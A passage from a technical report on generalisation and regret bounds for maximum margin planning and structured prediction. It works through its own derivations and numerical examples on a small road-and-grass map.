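Suppose the learner is given this map 100 times, with any non-negative costs allowed. (The arithmetic from here to the end of this part is this report's own.) The smallest separating weights are 0 for road and 1 for grass, so ‖w*‖ is 1 and the best λ is about 3.16. In the first round all costs are zero, and the planner may well pick the grass route, with a path loss of 5. The correction sets the grass cost to 1.58 and would make the road cost negative, so the learner resets the road cost to zero. In every later round the demonstrated road is the cheapest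 route, while the grass cost varies and settles near 1. The total path loss over 100 rounds is therefore at most 5, while the bound is 316 and the maximum possible loss is 500.

Some of that looseness comes from the method of proof. Hazan and colleagues obtain regret that grows only with ln n, but this is regret on the regularised objective. To bound path loss, we have to add the penalty (λ/2)‖w*‖² in every round, and even the best choice of λ then gives a total of order √n. An older result by Martin Zinkevich, who co-wrote the planning papers, is more direct and needs no curvature. When it is applied to the hinge loss alone, with zero initial weights and a fixed step of ‖w*‖/(A√n), the regret is at most A‖w*‖√n, which is 94 on the example map. This bound has no logarithm, so the one in the planning theorems comes from the penalty.

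For separable demonstrations, the classic perceptron proof gives a still better bound. Suppose the learner adds ΔF(p̂ₜ) to the weights only when the planned path has a positive loss. Each correction raises w*·w by at least the path loss. It raises ‖w‖² by at most A², because the planned path cost no more than the demonstrated one. After m corrections the total path loss is at most A‖w*‖√m, and if every positive loss is at least 1, then m is no larger than the total loss. The total loss is therefore at most (A‖w*‖)², or 89 on the example map, however many rounds follow. Despite this better worst-case bound, the perceptron had the highest test error of the three methods in the 2007 handwriting experiment.

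### From total loss to expected loss

The regret bound holds for any sequence of planning problems, even one chosen to mislead the learner. To say something about new maps, we now assume that the problems are independent draws from one source. The conversion that Ratliff and colleagues used in 2007 comes from Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*. Let w̄ be the mean of w₁ to wₙ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the 2007 paper states,

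expected path loss of w̄ ≤ (1/n) Σₜ hₜ(wₜ) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Since wₜ does not depend on problem t, the expected value of hₜ(wₜ), given the earlier problems, is the expected hinge loss of wₜ on a new problem. The difference between this expected value and the observed loss therefore has mean zero, given the earlier problems. If the losses lie in an interval of length b, Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to such sequences, shows that the average difference is at most b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. By convexity, the average expected hinge loss of w₁ to wₙ is an upper bound on the expected path loss of w̄.

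The printed confidence term corresponds to b = 2 in this inequality. Combining it with the printed regret bound gives the result that the two theorems appear to promise:

expected path loss of w̄ ≤ (1/n) Σₜ hₜ(w*) + ‖w*‖√((1 + ln n)/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The hinge loss can exceed 2, though, because it contains a difference in path costs, which grows with the weights. If M is the largest possible path loss, the hinge loss can reach M + A‖wₜ‖, and the derivation above only guarantees that ‖wₜ‖ is at most A/λ. With the best λ, this limit on ‖wₜ‖ grows almost as fast as √n, so the confidence term would shrink only like 1/√(ln n).

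We can repair this by fixing a number B in advance and scaling the weights back to norm B whenever they exceed it. Then b is at most M + AB. With λ = A√(2(1 + ln n))/(B√n), the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every w* of norm at most B at once (own derivation):

expected path loss of w̄ ≤ (1/n) Σₜ hₜ(w*) + √2·AB√((1 + ln n)/n) + (M + AB)√(ln(1/δ)/2n).

If some weight vector of norm at most B separates the demonstrations, the first term is zero, and B can be as small as 1/γ. Someone who does not know the margin can run the learner with k values of B, replace δ by δ/k in each bound, and keep the best one. For problems like those on the road and grass map, with A = 9.4, B = 1, M = 5, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the second and third terms add up to 4.9 (own arithmetic), barely below the largest possible loss.

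### Averaged weights and a single pass

The guarantee is for w̄ because convexity gives no bound for the last weights, w_n, which an unusual demonstration may have just made worse. Path loss itself is not convex, so this step has to use the hinge loss. For example, suppose one route has three sandy cells, a second has three muddy cells, and a third has one of each (own example). The first two have a path loss of 1 and the third a loss of 2, and the demonstration crosses many cells of both kinds. With costs of 0 for sand and 4 for mud, the planner takes the sandy route, and with the costs swapped, it takes the muddy one. With the mean costs, 2 and 2, it takes the third route, which has twice the loss.

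If we are willing to pick one of the n weight vectors at random instead of averaging, neither convexity nor the hinge loss is needed. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that their bounds hold for arbitrary online learners. We can apply Azuma's inequality to the path losses themselves, which never exceed M. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected path loss, averaged over the random pick, is then at most

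(1/n) Σₜ Lₜ(p̂ₜ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/2n).

If the 100 problems in the earlier example had been independent draws with the same total loss of 5, this bound would be 0.66 instead of 4.9 (own arithmetic). It is lower because it uses the losses the planner actually incurred, while the other version uses the maximum that the regret theorem allows. The random pick therefore gives a much better guarantee to someone who has run the learner and recorded its losses. The regret theorem is more useful before the run, since it explains why those losses should be low.

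Both versions require the learner to plan on each problem before seeing its demonstration, and they count only that first attempt. A second pass through the demonstrations would test the weights on problems already used to train them. The algorithm in the 2006 experiments also reused demonstrations, since it used all of them at every step. The algorithm in the 2007 paper returns the single weight vector with the lowest training objective, not the mean, and the handwriting experiment used steps of 1/(2√t) instead of 1/(λt). The bound therefore does not strictly apply to the experiments published alongside it.

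Both papers give an optimisation theorem for the batch algorithm. With a constant step α ≤ 1/λ, the distance between the weights and the minimiser of the training objective shrinks by a constant factor per step until it is about √(αC²/λ), where C bounds the length of the subgradients. At the largest permitted step, α = 1/λ, each update replaces the old weights with the latest correction (own derivation), so getting close to the minimiser requires smaller steps. The theorem concerns how well the algorithm fits the training maps, so a guarantee for the minimiser on new maps needs a different kind of proof, such as one based on covering numbers.

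### A faster rate for the regularised objective

The conversion above adds a term of order 1/√n even when the regret is much smaller than √n. In 2008, Kakade and Tewari showed in *On the Generalization Ability of Online Strongly Convex Programming Algorithms* how to avoid this term for objectives with a squared-norm penalty. They name the 2007 planning bound as one that their result tightens.

Let C(w) be the expected value of the regularised objective on a new problem, and w° the weights that minimise it. Suppose the objective for any one problem lies between 0 and b, and that no subgradient is longer than G. Write Reg for the regret on the regularised objective. With probability at least 1 − 4δ ln n,

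C(w̄) − C(w°) ≤ Reg/n + (4G/n)√(Reg·ln(1/δ)/λ) + max(16G²/λ, 6b)·ln(1/δ)/n.

We know that Reg is at most G²(1 + ln n)/(2λ), so for a fixed λ every term shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithms.

The improvement comes from analysing the difference between the average loss of w₁ to wₙ and the average loss of w°. Each average fluctuates by about 1/√n, depending on whether the problems happened to be hard, but the two fluctuate together. When wₜ is close to w°, both give nearly the same loss on any problem, so the difference varies little. The curvature of the objective ensures that weights with nearly optimal expected loss are close to w°. Kakade and Tewari show that the variance of the difference is at most 4G²/λ times the excess expected loss, and then use Freedman's inequality, a relative of Azuma's that takes the variance into account.

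Because of its large constants, the bound improves on the cruder argument only when there are many demonstrations. With G = 1, λ = 0.1, b = 2 and a total failure probability of 0.05, the last two terms come to 0.13 for 10,000 demonstrations, while the cruder argument adds 0.05. For a million demonstrations, the last two terms come to 0.0014, and the cruder argument adds 0.0049 (own arithmetic).

The bound also has a different comparison point, C(w°), which is an expected value that the learner cannot compute from the training data and which includes the penalty (λ/2)‖w°‖². To guarantee a small *path loss*, λ must shrink as n grows so that the penalty vanishes. But the other terms are proportional to 1/(λn), and balancing them against the penalty gives a rate of about 1/√n again (own derivation). The refinement shows that the learner approaches the best regularised weights quickly, but it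 does not give a faster rate for the path loss itself than the original bound does.

For the ordinary support vector machine, Kakade and Tewari keep the weights within a ball of radius 1/√λ, which makes the range b equal to 3/2 + R/√λ. In planning, zero weights give a hinge loss of at most M, so the best weights have norm at most √(2M/λ). If the learner stays within that radius, b is at most 2M + A√(2M/λ) (own derivation).

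### Planners that are not exact

The proof assumes an exact planner in two places. During training, the planner must find the path that minimises cost minus loss, because the subgradient comes from that path. On new maps, it must find the lowest-cost path, or the hinge loss no longer bounds the path loss.

The 2007 paper, whose title in the proceedings is *(Approximate) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, examines what happens when the subgradients are only approximate. A γ′-subgradient of a function c at w is a vector g with

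c(w′) ≥ c(w) + g·(w′ − w) − γ′c(w)  for all w′.

(The paper writes γ for this constant.) The plane may now rise above the function by up to a fraction γ′ of the function's value at w. In the derivation, this adds γ′cₜ(wₜ) to each round's inequality. Moving these terms to the left and dividing by 1 − γ′ gives

(1/n) Σₜ Lₜ(p̂ₜ) ≤ (1/(1 − γ′))·[(1/n) Σₜ hₜ(w*) + ‖w*‖√((1 + ln n)/n)].

With γ′ = 0.1 the bound is 11% larger, and with γ′ = 0.5 it doubles. For separable demonstrations the limit is still zero.

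Ratliff and colleagues also prove that an approximate planner gives approximate subgradients. If the planner always finds a path whose score is at least η times the best score, the path's features are a (1 − η)-subgradient of the best score. They acknowledge that the regret result requires a different kind of subgradient.

The reason is that the hinge loss is the difference between the best loss-adjusted score and the demonstration's score (own explanation). Suppose these are 101 and 100. A planner with η = 0.99 may be off by 1.01, which is only 1% of the best score but more than the hinge loss of 1. Leaving the penalty aside, γ′ would have to exceed 1, and the factor 1/(1 − γ′) would be meaningless. Route planning adds a further obstacle, because scores are costs with the sign reversed and so are usually negative when costs are positive. If the best score is −100, a planner with η = 0.99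 would have to score at least −99, which is better than the best.

An error measured in units of cost is easier to handle (own derivation). Suppose the training planner returns a path q whose cost minus loss is within ε of the minimum. Then F(pₜ) − F(q) satisfies the subgradient inequality for the hinge loss with an error of at most ε, and the bound on the average path loss rises by ε. If the planner that drives the robot is also within ε of the lowest cost, the bound rises by another ε. If that planner is guaranteed to return a path within 5% of the lowest cost, and routes cost about 40, the second ε would be about 2.

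Exact planning is hard during training because subtracting the loss can make cell costs negative. In the first round, when all weights are zero, every cell off the demonstrated path has a negative adjusted cost. An ordinary route planner cannot handle such a map, just as it cannot handle negative learned costs. One exact solution is to limit paths to H cells and plan over pairs of a cell and the number of moves so far, which takes about H times as much computation (own suggestion). The path loss must then count repeated visits to a cell separately.

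### Claims about the size of the problem

In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues described their regret as inversely proportional to the margin and independent of the size of the policy to be learned. In 2007 they compared their bound with earlier ones based on covering numbers. They wrote that most existing techniques introduce a factor of log b, where b is the number of bits that the predictor outputs, and that their approach removes this factor. They later summarised the work as an improvement on the batch bounds and the first online theory for this kind of problem.

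The derivation supports the literal claim, because the numbers of paths, cells, output bits and features do not appear in it. A map with ten times as many cells gives the same bound if A, M and ‖w*‖ stay the same. However, A and M are totals over a path, so they can grow with its length.

Ratliff and colleagues (2006) made an exception for a loss of 1 on every path other than the demonstration. They expected the bound for this loss to scale with the size of the domain, but gave no derivation. The argument above also holds for this loss, with the fixed margin replacing the loss-scaled one, so we can check whether the terms of the resulting bound depend on the size of the domain (own derivation).

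It affects the bound in two ways. The largest possible loss is now 1 rather than some number of cells, while A still grows with the length of the paths, so the bound is larger relative to the loss it limits. Also, ‖w*‖ has to be large enough that even the path most similar to the demonstration has a cost at least 1 higher. A finer grid contains more paths that nearly match the demonstration, and their features differ less from the demonstration's.

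On the road and grass map with its original three routes, the second effect is absent. The smallest weights for a fixed margin are 0 for road and 0.25 for grass, and the bound allows 79 wrong routes in 100 rounds (own arithmetic, as are the figures below). That is slightly worse than the 316 cells out of 500 for the loss-scaled margin. If the near-copy from the previous section is added, in which a cell at the road's edge replaces one road cell, the grass cost has to rise to 10. The bound then allows 3,159 wrong routes in 100 rounds, so it is vacuous. With the loss-scaled margin and a smoothed loss of 0.1 for the edge cell, the smallest weights do not change, and the bound is still 316 cells.

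## The bound for max-margin Markov networks and whether it covers paths

The regret argument applies to a learner that makes a single pass through the demonstrations. A learner that instead minimises the training objective over all demonstrations at once needs a bound that holds for every candidate weight vector. Taskar and colleagues published such a bound in 2003 for labelling problems such as reading handwritten words.

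### The theorem

A max-margin Markov network assigns a label to each of l positions, for example one of k = 26 letters to each character of a word. Edges link positions whose labels affect each other, such as neighbouring characters. Each edge has a feature vector that depends on the input and on the two labels at its ends. The score of a whole labelling is the dot product of w with the sum of these vectors, and the network returns the labelling with the highest score. The per-label loss is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

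Theorem 6.1 of the paper says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected per-label loss ≤ average training margin loss + √{(K/n)·[(Rₑ‖w‖q/m)²·(ln n + ln l + ln q + ln k) + ln(1/δ)]}.

Here Rₑ is the largest norm of any one edge's feature vector, and q is the largest number of edges that meet at one position, which is 2 for a word. As before, m is the margin before we scale the weights to norm 1, so ‖w‖/m is 1/γ. (The paper writes γ for our m, and m for our n, the number of examples.) The paper does not specify the constant K, so the theorem shows how the bound scales but not its numerical value.

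The number of features, d, does not appear in the bound. This suits the paper's kernels, which let a learner use very many features without listing them. In the paper's handwriting experiment, each character was a 16 × 8 pixel image. The network made 16% fewer errors than a conditional random field, the standard probabilistic method of the time, when its features were the pixels, and 45% fewer when it used a cubic kernel, which in effect adds products of three pixels.

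As printed, the theorem holds "for any γ > 0", which could suggest that we may choose the margin after seeing the training losses. Mohri states the theorem with the margin fixed in advance in his lecture slides, *Structured Prediction*. To try several margins, we can divide δ among them, as we did for several values of B in the previous section.

### The margin loss on the training examples

The first term on the right is the margin loss, which differs from the structured hinge loss. For one training example, it is the largest per-label loss the network could incur if the score of each labelling shifted by up to m times its number of wrong labels. The correct labelling has no wrong labels, so its score stays fixed.

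For planning, this means that an adversary may lower or raise the cost of each path p by up to m·Lᵢ(p). A wrong path can be chosen as the lowest-cost path only if the demonstration's cost advantage over it is at most m per unit of path loss. The adversary must also be able to bring its cost below the costs of the other wrong paths when those are raised as far as allowed. If every advantage is greater than m per unit of path loss, the margin loss is zero.

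The map from the first section, with eight road cells and a shortcut over three grass cells, shows the difference from the hinge loss. The arithmetic is this report's own, and losses are measured in cells.

| Weights (road, grass) | Demonstration's advantage | Path loss | Hinge loss | Margin loss, m = 1 | Margin loss, m = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 2.2) | 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 3 | 3 |
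| (1, 2.8) | 2.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 3.2) | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hinge loss falls gradually as the advantage grows, while the margin loss stays at 3 and then drops to 0. The margin loss never exceeds the largest possible path loss, so it avoids the problem that the unbounded hinge loss caused for the confidence term in the previous section. But it is not convex, so it is hard to minimise directly.

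The theorem still applies to weights trained by maximum margin planning if we set m to ½ and double the training hinge loss (own derivation). Suppose the adversary can choose a path p at m = ½. Then the demonstration's advantage over p is at most Lᵢ(p)/2, so the hinge loss is at least Lᵢ(p) − Lᵢ(p)/2, which is half the path loss. The margin loss at m = ½ is therefore at most twice the hinge loss.

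A larger m makes the last term of the theorem smaller but gives the adversary more freedom, so the training term cannot shrink. Taskar and colleagues compare this to the bias-variance trade-off.

### Covering single edges

The paper omits the proof for lack of space and refers to a longer version on Taskar's website, but we could not find that version. The paper does describe the main idea, which is to cover the feature differences of single edges instead of whole labellings. The reconstruction below is our own.

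Suppose that, on every edge, replacing w with another weight vector ŵ changes the score difference between the correct pair of labels and any other pair by at most ε. The score difference between the correct labelling and a wrong one is a sum over edges, and edges with correct labels at both ends contribute nothing. Each wrong label affects at most q edges, so the total changes by at most qε times the number of wrong labels. The adversary may make this kind of change, which explains why the margin loss is defined so unusually and why q appears next to 1/m in the bound.

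We now compare the training set with a second, imaginary sample of n examples from the same source. We use a cover with ε = m/(2q) and write ŵ for the member close to w. The loss of w on the second sample is at most the margin loss of ŵ there at level m/2. On the training set, the margin loss of ŵ at level m/2 is at most the margin loss of w at level m. So if the loss of w on the second sample is much higher than its margin loss at level m on the training set, the margin loss of ŵ at level m/2 is also much higher on the second sample than on the training set. This is unlikely for any single member of the cover, and adding up the probabilities over all members gives the bound.

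The remaining question is how large the cover has to be. Taskar and colleagues build on a result by Tong Zhang for linear functions. Roughly, to reproduce the values of w·v to within ε at N given points v of length at most r, the logarithm of the number of members needed is at most a constant times (‖w‖r/ε)² ln N. The points here are the edge differences, whose length is at most 2Rₑ. The two samples contain at most nlq edges in total, each with k² pairs of labels, so

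ln N ≤ ln n + ln l + ln q + 2 ln k.

These are the four logarithms in the theorem, apart from the factor of 2, which K can absorb. The weight norm replaces d because this cover only has to reproduce w on the points in the two samples, whereas the crude cover in the first section had to approximate w in all d directions.

### Collins's bound

If we covered whole labellings, there would be kˡ points per example, and ln N would contain l ln k. For a word of 8 letters, l ln k is 26, while ln l + ln q + 2 ln k is 9. For a sequence of 100 letters, the values are 326 and 12 (own arithmetic). The points would also have larger norms, since the feature vector of a whole labelling can have a norm of about lRₑ.

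According to Taskar and colleagues, an earlier bound by Michael Collins had both of these defects, since it grew linearly with l and depended on the norm of all the features together. They cite his 2001 workshop paper on parsing, *Parameter Estimation for Statistical Parsing Models*, but Collins says there that the margin bounds for two-class problems do not apply to parsing, and he leaves similar theorems to future work. The linear bound probably comes from a later version of that work. The workshop paper does limit the perceptron to (A/γ)² mistakes on separable examples, which is the fixed-margin counterpart of the perceptron bound in the previous section.

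The two approaches also measure error differently. Collins counts an output as wrong if any part of it is wrong, while the 2003 theorem bounds the average fraction of wrong labels. If 1% of the labels in sequences of 100 are wrong, every sequence could contain an error. To bound the probability of any error, we have to multiply the 2003 bound by the sequence length l (own derivation), so part of its advantage comes from using a less strict measure of error.

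Taskar and colleagues add that their bound does not depend on l if l is at most a constant times n. In that case ln l is at most ln n plus a constant, so the ln n term already accounts for it.

### A path as a chain of steps

Labelling a chain is a route-planning problem. Mohri draws a graph with a column for each position and, in each column, a node for each label. The links between neighbouring columns carry the edge scores, so the best labelling is the best route from the first column to the last. To apply the theorem to planning, we need to translate the other way, from routes on a map to labellings of a chain.

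The natural choice is one variable per step, whose value is the cell that the robot occupies at that step (own derivation, as is the rest of this section unless a source is named). There are H variables, so l = H, and k is the number of cells on the map. Each variable has an edge to the previous step and one to the next, so q is 2. The score of an edge is minus the cost of the cell that the robot enters, which makes Rₑ equal to R. We can leave out the start cell because every allowed path includes it. The theorem becomes

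expected share of wrong steps ≤ average training margin loss + √{(K/n)·[(4R²/γ²)(ln n + ln H + ln 2k) + ln(1/δ)]}.

With 1,000 demonstrations, paths of up to 100 cells and a map of 100 × 100 cells, the logarithms add up to 21.4. Making the paths ten times as long, or giving the map ten times as many cells, adds 2.3, which raises the square root by about 5% if γ stays the same. The regret bound in the previous section contains neither of these logarithms. For very large maps, we can replace k by (2H − 1)², the number of cells a robot can reach in H − 1 moves from a given start.

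The factor of 4 comes from q². A more careful proof would remove it, because a step's cost depends only on the cell the robot enters, so a wrong label changes one cost, not two.

Longer demonstrations do not help satisfy the bound, since each still counts as one example. London, Huang and colleagues observe in *Collective Stability in Structured Prediction* that structured predictors often learn from a few large examples. The existing distribution-free bounds, they note, offer no guarantee for such learning, despite much evidence that it works.

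### Wrong steps and wrong cells

The chain translation has a serious problem with timing. Suppose the demonstration has 100 cells, and an alternative path detours through one extra cell after the tenth, then follows the demonstration to the goal one step late. Its path loss is 1, since it visits only one cell that the demonstrator did not. But the robot is in a different cell from the demonstrator at every step from 11 to 100, so the chain counts 90 wrong labels.

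The theorem remains valid because the path loss never exceeds the number of wrong steps, but it is nearly useless because the margin must now grow with that number. The demonstration's advantage over the detour is the cost of one cell, which is at most R‖w‖, so γ cannot exceed R/90. Even if K were 1, it would take more than 900,000 demonstrations to bring the complexity term below 1, the largest possible share of wrong steps. Choosing a larger margin does not help, because the adversary can then choose the detour, which adds about 0.9 to the training loss for that demonstration.

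Another translation avoids the problem by using one variable per cell of the map, with two values, visited and not visited.

| | Handwritten word | One variable per step | One variable per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of variables, l | about 8 letters | H | cells on the map |
| Values per variable, k | 26 | cells on the map | 2 |
| What counts as wrong | a wrong letter | a step spent in a different cell | a cell on only one of the two paths |

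Under this translation, the late detour has one wrong label, as it should. But the theorem divides the number of wrong labels by l, which is now the number of cells on the map. On a map of 10,000 cells, a 100-cell path that shares no cells with a demonstration of the same length has 200 wrong labels, or 2%. The complexity term would have to be well below 0.02 for the bound to be informative.

The proof is easier to repair than the statement. Let D(p) be the number of cells that lie on exactly one of the two paths p and pᵢ. If ŵ and w agree on the cost of every cell to within ε, the cost difference between the two paths changes by at most εD(p). We can therefore let the adversary change the cost of p in proportion to D(p), and still measure the damage by the path loss divided by H. The cover now needs only one point per cell per map. Write γ_D for the cost advantage per differing cell when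 the weights have norm 1. With a new constant K,

expected path loss/H ≤ average training margin loss + √{(K/n)·[(R/γ_D)² ln(nk) + ln(1/δ)]},

where k is again the number of cells on the map and the training losses are also divided by H. The path length no longer appears under the square root, except through γ_D.

Using D(p) makes the margin smaller, because the usual path loss counts only the cells that p adds, while D(p) also counts the demonstrated cells that p leaves out. On the road and grass map with three routes, weights of 0 for road and 1 for grass give the demonstrated route an advantage of 5 over the grass route. The grass route has a path loss of 5 and leaves out eight road cells, so its D is 13. The margin therefore falls from 1 to 0.38, and keeping the complexity term the same size takes nearly seven times as many demonstrations, ignoring the logarithms.

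Smoothed losses still help, but in a different part of the bound. The near-copy of the demonstration, with one cell at the road's edge, differs from it in two cells and costs only 0.1 more under the same weights. Requiring a margin over the near-copy would reduce γ_D to 0.05. Instead, we can keep the margin at just under 0.38 and let the adversary choose the near-copy, which adds only its smoothed loss of 0.1 cells to the training term.

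### Path lengths, forbidden moves and chance

A chain has a fixed number of variables, but paths on the same map differ in length. Usually, a robot that arrives early waits at the goal, with zero features, until step H. Dividing the loss by H then makes errors on short routes look small. For example, a 20-cell route that is wrong throughout has a loss of 0.2 if H is 100. The version with one variable per cell needs no waiting. If we instead divide each path's loss by the length of its own demonstration, we have to cap the result at 1, because a planned path can have more wrong cells than the demonstration has cells.

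The 2003 paper also allows every combination of labels as an output, whereas a robot can move only to a neighbouring cell. It is better to restrict the planner and the adversary to allowed paths than to give forbidden moves a large penalty, because the weight on that penalty would add to ‖w‖ and make the bound worse. The proof never uses the forbidden combinations, so it still holds if the map, start and goal determine which paths are allowed. The restriction also reduces the number of points to cover in the chain version, because each cell has at most eight neighbours.

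The theorem as stated does not cover moves with random outcomes, although the 2006 planning paper does. With such moves, the planner chooses a policy, meaning an action for each cell, and the cost is an average over the possible routes. The robot's cell at step t depends partly on chance, so it cannot serve as a label that the planner picks. Labelling each cell with an action does not work either, because an action's effect on the average cost depends on how often the robot reaches that cell, which depends on its actions elsewhere. The score is therefore no longer a sum over edges.

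The repaired proof extends to this case if the path loss depends only on the expected number of visits to each cell and the planner knows the probabilities of the outcomes. We replace D by the sum, over all cells, of the difference in expected visits. The average cost is still the sum of each cell's cost multiplied by its expected visits, so an error of ε per cell changes a cost difference by at most εD.

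A recorded demonstration, however, is a single run, not an average. Suppose the robot slips at a bend one time in ten, crossing three extra grass cells when it does, and that it slipped during the recording. If grass has a positive cost, the demonstrator's policy has a lower average cost than the recorded run, so the recording fails its margin requirement even if the planner has learned exactly the demonstrator's policy.

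## Later bounds for structured support vector machines

Someone training a planner will probably run the optimiser until the training objective stops falling, then keep the final weights. The regret bound covers only the average of the weights over a single pass through the demonstrations. The 2003 theorem for max-margin Markov networks covers the final weights, but its constant is unspecified and it contains logarithms of the path length and the map size. Later work on structured support vector machines gives explicit constants and sometimes removes the logarithms.

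### Leaving out one demonstration

Zhang (2004), in *Class-size Independent Generalization Analysis of Some Discriminative Multi-Category Classification Methods*, considered classifiers with a practically unlimited number of possible outputs, such as all parses of a sentence. Each input has its own set of candidate outputs. In planning, these are the allowed paths on a map. The bounds apply to the weights ŵ that minimise a regularised training objective, and they do not contain the number of candidates.

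Zhang's support vector machine bounds are for a fixed margin and limit the probability of a wrong output. The same argument works for the loss-scaled margin (own derivation), where it gives

expected path loss of ŵ ≤ min_w [expected hinge loss of w + (λ/2)‖w‖²] + A²/(λn).

As before, A is the greatest length of ΔF(p) over all problems and allowed paths. The bound is an oracle inequality, which means it compares ŵ with the weights someone would choose if they knew the source of the planning problems.

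To prove it, imagine n + 1 planning problems. Let v be the weights that minimise Σᵢ hᵢ(w) + (λn/2)‖w‖² over all of them, and let vₖ be the minimiser when we leave out problem k. Because of the penalty, each objective exceeds its minimum by at least λn/2 times the squared distance from its minimiser. Applying this to both objectives and adding the results gives

λn‖vₖ − v‖² ≤ hₖ(vₖ) − hₖ(v) ≤ A‖vₖ − v‖.

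The second inequality holds because the hinge loss changes by at most A per unit of change in the weights. Leaving out problem k therefore moves the weights by at most A/(λn) and raises the hinge loss on that problem by at most A²/(λn). Since vₖ depends only on the other n problems, the expected value of hₖ(vₖ) is the expected hinge loss of ŵ on a new problem. Since v is a minimiser, its average hinge loss plus penalty is no larger than that of any fixed w. The proof still works if we restrict the weights to a convex set, for example to keep costs non-negative.

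For a given w*, the best choice is λ = √2·A/(‖w*‖√n), which gives

expected path loss of ŵ ≤ expected hinge loss of w* + √2·A‖w*‖/√n.

The last term is the one we derived from the regret argument, but without the factor √(1 + ln n). It is at most 2√2·HR‖w*‖/√n, because A is at most 2HR. If paths become twice as long and ‖w*‖ stays the same, we need four times as many demonstrations to get the same bound in cells. H cancels in the bound on the per-step loss.

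Zhang also proves a faster rate for separable problems. If w* satisfies every margin requirement on every problem the source can produce, then in the limit as λ goes to zero, the probability of a wrong output is at most (A‖w*‖)²/(n + 1). Zhang notes that this matches Collins's bound for the perceptron. With the loss-scaled margin, the same expression bounds the expected path loss if every path other than the demonstration has a path loss of at least 1 (own derivation).

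For problems like those on the road and grass map, with A = 9.4, ‖w*‖ = 1, 100 demonstrations and a largest possible loss of 5, the general bound is 1.3 cells and the separable bound is 0.88 (own arithmetic). The earlier bound for averaged weights was 4.9, but it held with 95% probability, whereas Zhang's bounds are on the average over all training sets. Markov's inequality can convert a bound on the average into a 95% guarantee, but only by multiplying it by 20. The separable bound then becomes 17.6, which is vacuous because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

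The proof also assumes that the optimiser reaches the exact minimum. If the training objective is still ε above it, the weights are within √(2ε/λ) of ŵ, which adds at most A√(2ε/λ) to the bound (own derivation). In the example, ε must be below 0.00008 to keep this addition under 0.1 cells.

A bound without the number of outputs can still depend on that number through the loss. The first method that Zhang analyses adds up the hinge losses of all wrong outputs, so a single bad map counts once for every path that violates its margin. At zero weights on the 10 × 10 grid, that is about 4 × 10¹⁹ times. Zhang calls this a serious flaw and suggests a smoothed maximum instead of the sum:

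(1/p) ln(1 + Σ_q exp(p(1 − w·ΔF(q)))),

where q runs over the wrong outputs. As p grows, this approaches the hinge loss of the worst output, which is the form that maximum margin planning uses. With p = 1 and a margin of 0 instead of 1, it is the loss of a conditional random field. Zhang's bound holds for every p, with an excess term of at most A²/(λn). However, the smoothed loss at zero weights contains the logarithm of the number of paths divided by p. For a robot with eight moves and 100 steps, this can be as much as 208/p (own arithmetic).

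### Adding noise to the weights

David McAllester's 2007 bound applies to a planner that adds random noise to its weights before each plan. It is a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits the average loss of a randomly drawn predictor. Honorio and Jaakkola (2016), in *Structured Prediction: From Gaussian Perturbations to Linear-Time Principled Algorithms*, restated the bound and corrected a step in its proof.

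Their features are counts of parts, for instance how often a certain kind of edge occurs in a parse tree. On a map where every cell belongs to exactly one of d terrain classes, path features are also counts. Let ‖ΔF(p)‖₁ be the sum of the absolute differences between the counts of p and those of the demonstration, and divide the path loss by its largest possible value so that it lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all w at once,

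expected loss of the noisy planner ≤ T(w) + ‖w‖²/n + √{[‖w‖² ln(2nd/‖w‖²) + ln(n/δ)] / (2(n − 1))}.

T(w) is the average, over the demonstrations, of the largest loss among the paths p whose cost exceeds the demonstration's by no more than ‖ΔF(p)‖₁. It is zero if, on every training map, the cost of every other path p exceeds the demonstration's by more than ‖ΔF(p)‖₁.

The noisy planner multiplies w by α = √(2 ln(2nd/‖w‖²)) and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each component. The noise in a given component has absolute value at least α with probability at most ‖w‖²/(nd), so this happens in any of the d components with probability at most ‖w‖²/n. If it happens in none, the noise changes the cost difference between p and the demonstration by less than α‖ΔF(p)‖₁. A path that costs more than the demonstration under w by over ‖ΔF(p)‖₁ therefore still costs more after the scaling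 and noise, and the planner cannot choose it. This argument does not require the features to be counts (own observation).

The square root comes from the general PAC-Bayes theorem. The theorem's bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and a distribution fixed in advance, here the same noise centred at zero. For two such Gaussians, this divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, α²‖w‖²/2.

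Path length enters the bound only through the advantage that the demonstration needs. The late detour no longer causes the trouble it caused for the chain translation, because it adds one road cell and so its cost only has to be 1 higher, whenever it occurs. A parallel road with the same features, however, contributes its full loss, because its disadvantage and ‖ΔF(p)‖₁ are both zero.

On the road and grass map, the grass route replaces eight road cells with five grass cells, and its cost must exceed the demonstration's by more than 13. Costs of 0 per road cell and just over 2.6 per grass cell achieve this. With 100 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.49 times the largest loss, or 2.4 cells. These figures and the next ones are this report's own arithmetic. The bound is half the earlier 95% bound for averaged weights.

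However, the noise can make road costs negative, and an ordinary planner cannot use negative costs. With a road cost of 0, the noisy road cost is negative half the time. A road cost of 1 reduces this probability to less than 1%, but then the grass cost must rise to 4.2 and the bound becomes 0.76. The bound is also for the noisy planner, so it does not apply directly to a robot that plans with w itself.

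### Random paths instead of the worst one

Computing T(w) requires a search over all outputs, which is often intractable for structures more complicated than paths. Honorio and Jaakkola replace this search with a maximum over a random sample of outputs. Their bound requires about

½·max(1/ln(1/β), 32‖w‖²)·ln n

random outputs per example, where at least a share 1 − β of the outputs in the sampling distribution must have the largest possible loss. For the road and grass weights of norm 2.6 and 100 demonstrations, the part with ‖w‖² gives about 500 random paths per map (own arithmetic).

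The sampling distribution must satisfy two more conditions. First, the feature differences of the random outputs, each divided by its ℓ₁ norm, must average to nearly zero. Second, the distribution may depend on w only through the order in which w ranks the outputs. A local search that starts from a random output and accepts every change that improves the score meets the second condition.

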